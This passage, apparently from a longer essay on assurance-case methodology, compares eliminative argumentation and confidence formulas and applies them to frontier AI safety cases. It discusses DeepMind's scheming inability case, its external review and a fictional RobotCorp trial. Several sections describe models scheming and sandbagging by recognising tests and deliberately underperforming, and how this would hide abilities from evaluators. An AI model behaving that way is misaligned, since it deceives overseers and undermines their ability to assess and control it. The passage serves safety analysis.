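The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use defeaters differently. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires a logically sound argument that the system has the desired property, followed by a determined search for reasons to doubt that argument. A wholly negative argument instead starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and refutes every reason for believing it. In classical logic, refuting that claim establishes that the system is safe, so the two approaches can reach the same conclusion.

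Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer the positive form because it gives assessors a constructive case for what the system does right. They quote a colleague who calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate", although they acknowledge disagreement about how much of the debate assessors should see. They also point out that if two working components are enough to make a system safe, the system is not necessarily unsafe when one of them fails, because there may be a backup. Engineers who turn a positive argument into a negative one therefore have to justify that step separately. Bloomfield and colleagues still allow negative arguments and accept that they can help people overcome confirmation bias.

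They illustrate the method with a newly installed electric light. The positive argument is that the bulb, switch and wiring all work, so the light works. Someone then objects that all three might work today and fail next week. Until the engineers answer this objection, their software marks the main claim as unsupported, however many other objections they have refuted. They can revise the argument to cover future failures, refute the objection, or accept it as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is negligible. Under SEI's count, by contrast, a serious open doubt might only change the result from 20|20 to 19|20.

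The two methods also differ over whether refuting a doubt should increase confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views. On the first, resolving a doubt only restores the confidence the argument had before anyone raised it. On the second, finding and resolving the doubt raises confidence above that level. Assurance 2.0 takes the first view in its logical assessment, and SEI takes the second, which is closer to Cohen's. A case plausibly deserves more confidence after surviving serious criticism, but it does not follow that every criticism should add the same amount.

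### Adding probabilities after the logical check

Once an argument has passed the logical check, Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to state their subjective probability that each claim is true. An argument that passes can still deserve less than full confidence, because the people who judged it sound may be wrong. These confidence figures are meant to show where a case is weak and how much less assurance work a less dangerous system needs. Assessors are not supposed to use them to decide whether the case passes.

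Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its sub-claims. Writing c for confidence in a sub-claim and d for doubt, where d = 1 − c, the formulas were:

- Product: confidence in the claim is at least c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, if the sub-claims are independent.
- Sum of doubts: doubt about the claim is at most d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, or 1 if the sum is larger.

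If confidence in three sub-claims is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, multiplying the three figures gives an overall confidence of 0.612. Adding the doubts (0.1, 0.15 and 0.2) gives 0.45, which leaves a confidence of 0.55. The second result is lower because adding doubts doesn't assume that the sub-claims are independent.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use. Confidence falls at each step up the argument, so the main claim's figure is always very low. A case that rests on a hundred independent pieces of evidence, each with a confidence of 0.99, scores 0.37 with the product formula and 0 with the sum of doubts. The results also depend very little on the argument's structure.

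A low figure can be correct, as it was for the ten safeguards that all had to work. But Bloomfield and Rushby argue that two sub-claims may support the same conclusion in different ways, so that the second makes up for weaknesses in the first. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product where each sub-claim depends on the one before it.

Their replacement method identifies which concerns each sub-claim eliminates. A concern is a specific scenario in which the main claim is false, and each scenario has a probability. Suppose the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that should never run but might run after a fault. Assessors are 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis. If the two methods miss things independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The old product formula gives 85.5%,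 less than either method gives alone.

The assessors must also consider whether the two methods are independent and adequate. If they are 90% confident of this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%. This seems too low if independence is the only worry, because testing alone gave 95%. By their own rule for evidence that overlaps completely, the combined figure should be at least as high as the higher of the two methods' separate figures. Multiplying by 90% in effect assumes that if the methods are not independent, neither provides any support.

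For sub-claims that cover separate hazards, the method takes an average weighted by each hazard's share of the total risk. Weighting resolves Graydon's objections to SEI's count, at least in principle. An important concern counts for more than a trivial one, and splitting a concern in two also splits its weight, so the total doesn't change. However, someone has to supply the weights, and they are matters of judgement.

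### Has anyone validated the numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence, not including SEI's count. Most of the twelve used either Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probabilities of connected claims affect one another, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps disbelief separate from lack of evidence. They tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the exercise.

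In one counterexample, the safety of a system depended on whether engineers had identified all its hazards. When confidence in the list of hazards fell from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 89.5% to 86.4%. In another, overall confidence stayed high even though one of twenty sub-claims had almost no support, because the other nineteen were strong.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the methods. One group ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but nobody had checked whether the experts were right. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide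 whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because the logical check comes before the calculation. No assessor would accept a list of hazards that is almost certainly incomplete, so the calculation would never begin. If someone did the calculation anyway, their formula would still give a sensible answer, a confidence of 0.009%.

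Graydon and Holloway also showed that averages can depend on how people divide a claim. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones, all at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally and assessors would have less confidence in each smaller piece of evidence. Their own weighted formula provides a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces share the weight of the original sub-claim.

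These replies deal with the most extreme counterexamples, but they don't show that the method's figures are accurate. Graydon and Holloway placed the burden of proof on the people proposing a method, and asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby offer derivations and worked examples instead.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that they preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Their most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters, and comparing a case with a checklist. The obstacles they mentioned to assessing confidence included extra work, poor guidance, subjective results, and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The interviewers recruited people from their own professional networks, so the sample may not represent the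 industry. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge such scepticism, including doubts that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number", and hope that simpler calculations used alongside expert review will overcome it.

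## What has been carried over to safety cases for frontier AI?

People who write safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have adopted defeaters but not the Baconian measure. No published frontier AI safety case, or proposal for one, appears to use Cohen's grades or SEI's i|n count. The most detailed study of confidence in these cases uses ordinary probabilities.

### Confidence in a cyber-misuse case

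Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an inability argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. An inability argument holds that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. (A control argument accepts that the model could cause the harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it.) Their example came from a template by Goemans and colleagues (2024). Its main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model would not help attackers carry out known kinds of cyberattack and poses no risk of new kinds.

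Developers cannot test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a hypothetical argument that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument allows one day to notice the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. They attached two defeaters: new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure to keep the model running might ignore the shutdown procedure.

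Barrett and colleagues wanted to express confidence as a number because it could help a developer decide when it had done enough safety work, compare different arguments, and explain the risk to executives. Makers of cars and aircraft can look up how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but AI developers have no such standard. Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0, whose creators regard confidence as a degree of belief and therefore as a probability. They knew that many engineers distrust such figures. By their count, only one of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed viewed quantitative methods positively, and 13 viewed them negatively. They cite SEI's 2015 report on eliminative argumentation but do not discuss its Baconian measure as an alternative.

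The seven-day argument has seven components: three pieces of evidence, an assumption behind each, and the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. With invented confidence figures of between 0.6 and 0.9, the product formula gives the whole argument about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts formula gives 0. Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 95%, giving every component the same confidence, p:

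- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.9929

Each component therefore needs a confidence of about 99.3%, and these components are only a small part of the full case. By the same calculation, an argument with a hundred components would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in predictions such as whether executives would shut down their own product.

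Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use, so not every AI safety case has to reach 99.3%. But this argument fails if any of its three steps fails, so a low figure may well be right here. The steps are probably not independent, though, since the same team and budget could support all three.

### Estimating, finding and ordering the doubts

Barrett and colleagues also wanted to know how likely each defeater in the template was to be sound. They had no expert panel, so they used language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model now far behind the best, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. They report that on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often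 events happened more closely than the human forecasters' did.

The panel gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme and so defeat the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities, received 19%. When the researchers repeated the exercise, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points, and the researchers count this in the method's favour. However, copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A figure of 71% is also hard to interpret when the doubt is as loosely worded as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring."

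The study's other proposals are closer to SEI's practice. One is a checklist for finding defeaters, with four headings: fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases. Developers using it would ask, for example, whether "uplift" means the same thing throughout the argument, and whether they picked a test so difficult that a model's failure proves little. Barrett and colleagues also recommend three rounds of criticism, first by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally by outsiders. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor is arguing the other side. They adopt the search for doubts but take no position on whether eliminating a defeater raises confidence, as SEI's count assumes, or only restores it.

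They also propose an order for investigating defeaters. Developers should start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the biggest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is sound + confidence gained by refuting it) ÷ effort

Each term can also carry a weight. In an invented example with all weights set to 1, the doubt about unnoticed attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt about the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should investigate unnoticed attacks first. This ranking resembles Cohen's ordering of relevant variables, but it is used to schedule work. A doubt can rank higher because it is easy to investigate, whereas Cohen ranked variables only by their power to expose a false claim.

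### What developers have published

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not meet these requirements.

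DeepMind itself listed some defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They did not try to assess overall confidence in it because too many defeaters were still open.

The reviewers graded the test evidence using five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They avoided numbers because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. In their judgement, the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational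 awareness. These grades are ordinal, like Cohen's, and are lower when the tests are unlike the conditions the claim covers, but they are not based on an ordered series of tests as Cohen's are.

The reviewers also raised a serious doubt about the case's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The harm did not require stealth, because the usual checks failed to stop a mistake from reaching a privileged system.

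In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the company was still writing a framework for them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from early research to public release, such as sandboxed environments and close monitoring. It is unclear whether the company's safety cases will record defeaters or grade confidence.

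Developers of some leading models can no longer make the inability claim that Barrett and colleagues studied. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When suitably equipped, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Any safety case for Astra's cyber risk therefore has to rest on safeguards.

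### Eighteen defeaters in one case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, also expect inability arguments about scheming to become unworkable for the most capable systems. They are mainly concerned that a company can now produce a polished safety case, perhaps with AI's help, that the person approving the system does not understand. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, predict how it would change in new circumstances, and say what they do not understand and whether it matters.

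They tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's case, but it assumed oversight within Google, which a customer would not get by buying the model. RobotCorp therefore needed controls of its own. The team recorded 18 defeaters, with a status and a severity for each:

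| Part of the case | Defeaters | Still unresolved | Rated high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Inability | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Structure of the case | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 6 |

The team closed only one defeater, by withdrawing the assumption it attacked. On a rough version of SEI's count, the case would score 1|18. The team plans to remove the inability branch, which would also remove eleven open defeaters and change the score to 1|7 without anyone answering them.

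The list of doubts was more useful than the score would have been. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that serious defeaters led the team to add controls and to change the decision from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should invest in better controls and more evidence. The team also thought that no further evidence could settle whether working with the agent would change employees' behaviour in unforeseen ways. RobotCorp was imaginary and had no evidence for its new controls, so the trial shows that a list of doubts can change a design, but not that the resulting system would be safer.

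### Criticism from safety engineers

Listing doubts is only one part of how established industries use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers cite the success of safety cases in those industries but leave out much of the practice behind it. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduce hazards throughout the design process, not because test planes don't crash. Many frontier AI safety cases address only whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour.

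What engineers can do about a defeater depends on when they find it. Before training, they can change the training, but just before release they may only be able to add safeguards, narrow the claim or delay the release. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before training continues would partly meet this criticism.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. This is a particular problem for eliminative argumentation, since a reviewer cannot easily find the flaw in an unstated inference.

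### An illustration with two models

No developer has published Cohen's grades for a model, but an invented example shows how they would work. The claim is that a model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. Evaluators test two models under four sets of conditions, each including all the earlier ones. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples chosen to bring out the ability to help with a cyberattack.

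| Test | Conditions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Plain prompting | No serious help | No serious help |
| t2 | Expert prompting | No serious help | No serious help |
| t3 | Expert prompting and tools | No serious help | Serious help |
| t4 | Expert prompting, tools and fine-tuning | Serious help | Serious help |

The claim has grade 3\|4 for model A and 2\|4 for model B, so it has better support for A, though by an unknown margin. The unrestricted claim is false for both models, but the developer of A could still defend the narrower claim that the model gives no serious help unless someone fine-tunes it. That might be enough if the developer keeps control of the model, but not if anyone can download and retrain it.

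The result also depends on the order of the tests, since Cohen's method adds the most revealing variable first. Suppose evaluators decide that fine-tuning is the most revealing, and add it straight after plain prompting, followed by expert prompting and then tools. If fine-tuning alone makes A helpful, while B gives no serious help until it has tools, A falls to 1|4 and B rises to 3|4, so their ranking reverses even though neither model has changed.

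Suppose someone asks whether the models are sandbagging, meaning that they recognise tests and deliberately underperform. Until evaluators answer this doubt, none of the "No serious help" results in the table supports the claim, so both grades fall to 0|4. The "Serious help" results stand, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. SEI's count would only add one open doubt to each list, giving 3|5 for A and 2|5 for B.

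Ordinary probability can represent this problem, but only if someone includes it in the calculation. Suppose a third model gives no serious help in any of the four tests, and evaluators initially thought it equally likely to have the ability or to lack it. If a capable model has a 0.1 chance of going undetected in each test, independently of the others, the four results raise confidence that this model lacks the ability to 99.99%. If instead a capable model has a 0.1 chance of sandbagging in all four tests, and the tests would otherwise catch it, confidence rises only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, and more tests of the same kind would add nothing.

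Sandbagging has also been raised as a doubt about real safety cases. The reviewers of DeepMind's case complained that it did not rule out sandbagging. In the RobotCorp trial, the team considered the possibility that a model would recognise when it was being tested. They rated this a high-severity defeater for the inability branch but thought it did not apply to the control branches.

### How well the method suits AI

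Eliminative argumentation is attractive for AI mainly because it does not need a record of past failures. Developers worry most about harms that have rarely or never happened, in systems that have existed for months, so they have little data for estimating a failure rate. They can still state a doubt and investigate it. Outside criticism is also especially valuable when the company that writes the safety case profits from releasing the model. These are good reasons to search for doubts, but they do not show that anyone should count the results.

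Cohen's grades would at least show which conditions evaluators had tried. But grading requires an agreed list of relevant variables, which frontier AI doesn't have. Barrett and colleagues' checklist cannot serve as that list, because entries such as groupthink or "unknown unknowns" are not things an experimenter can vary. A short list for one kind of claim seems achievable, since access to tools and fine-tuning are obvious candidates for cyber abilities. Someone independent would have to fix the list and its order in advance, or developers could choose the version that made their own models look best.

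The doubts also tend to share causes. The RobotCorp team noted that both inability claims it inherited from DeepMind relied on the same kind of test, and that a single failure might defeat several of its safeguards at once. The priority score in the 2025 study assumes that defeaters are independent, and Barrett and colleagues say it needs to be extended to cases where they are not. Cohen's cumulative tests can show how variables interact only if they are all on the list.

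A grade applies to the model that evaluators tested, with the tools and memory it had at the time, so even a good grade would soon be out of date. RobotCorp's claim was to last three months, and moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have required revalidation before the agent could contribute code again. DeepMind's reviewers point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make a model more useful. A developer that claims its model lacks them may therefore be trying to build them into the next one.
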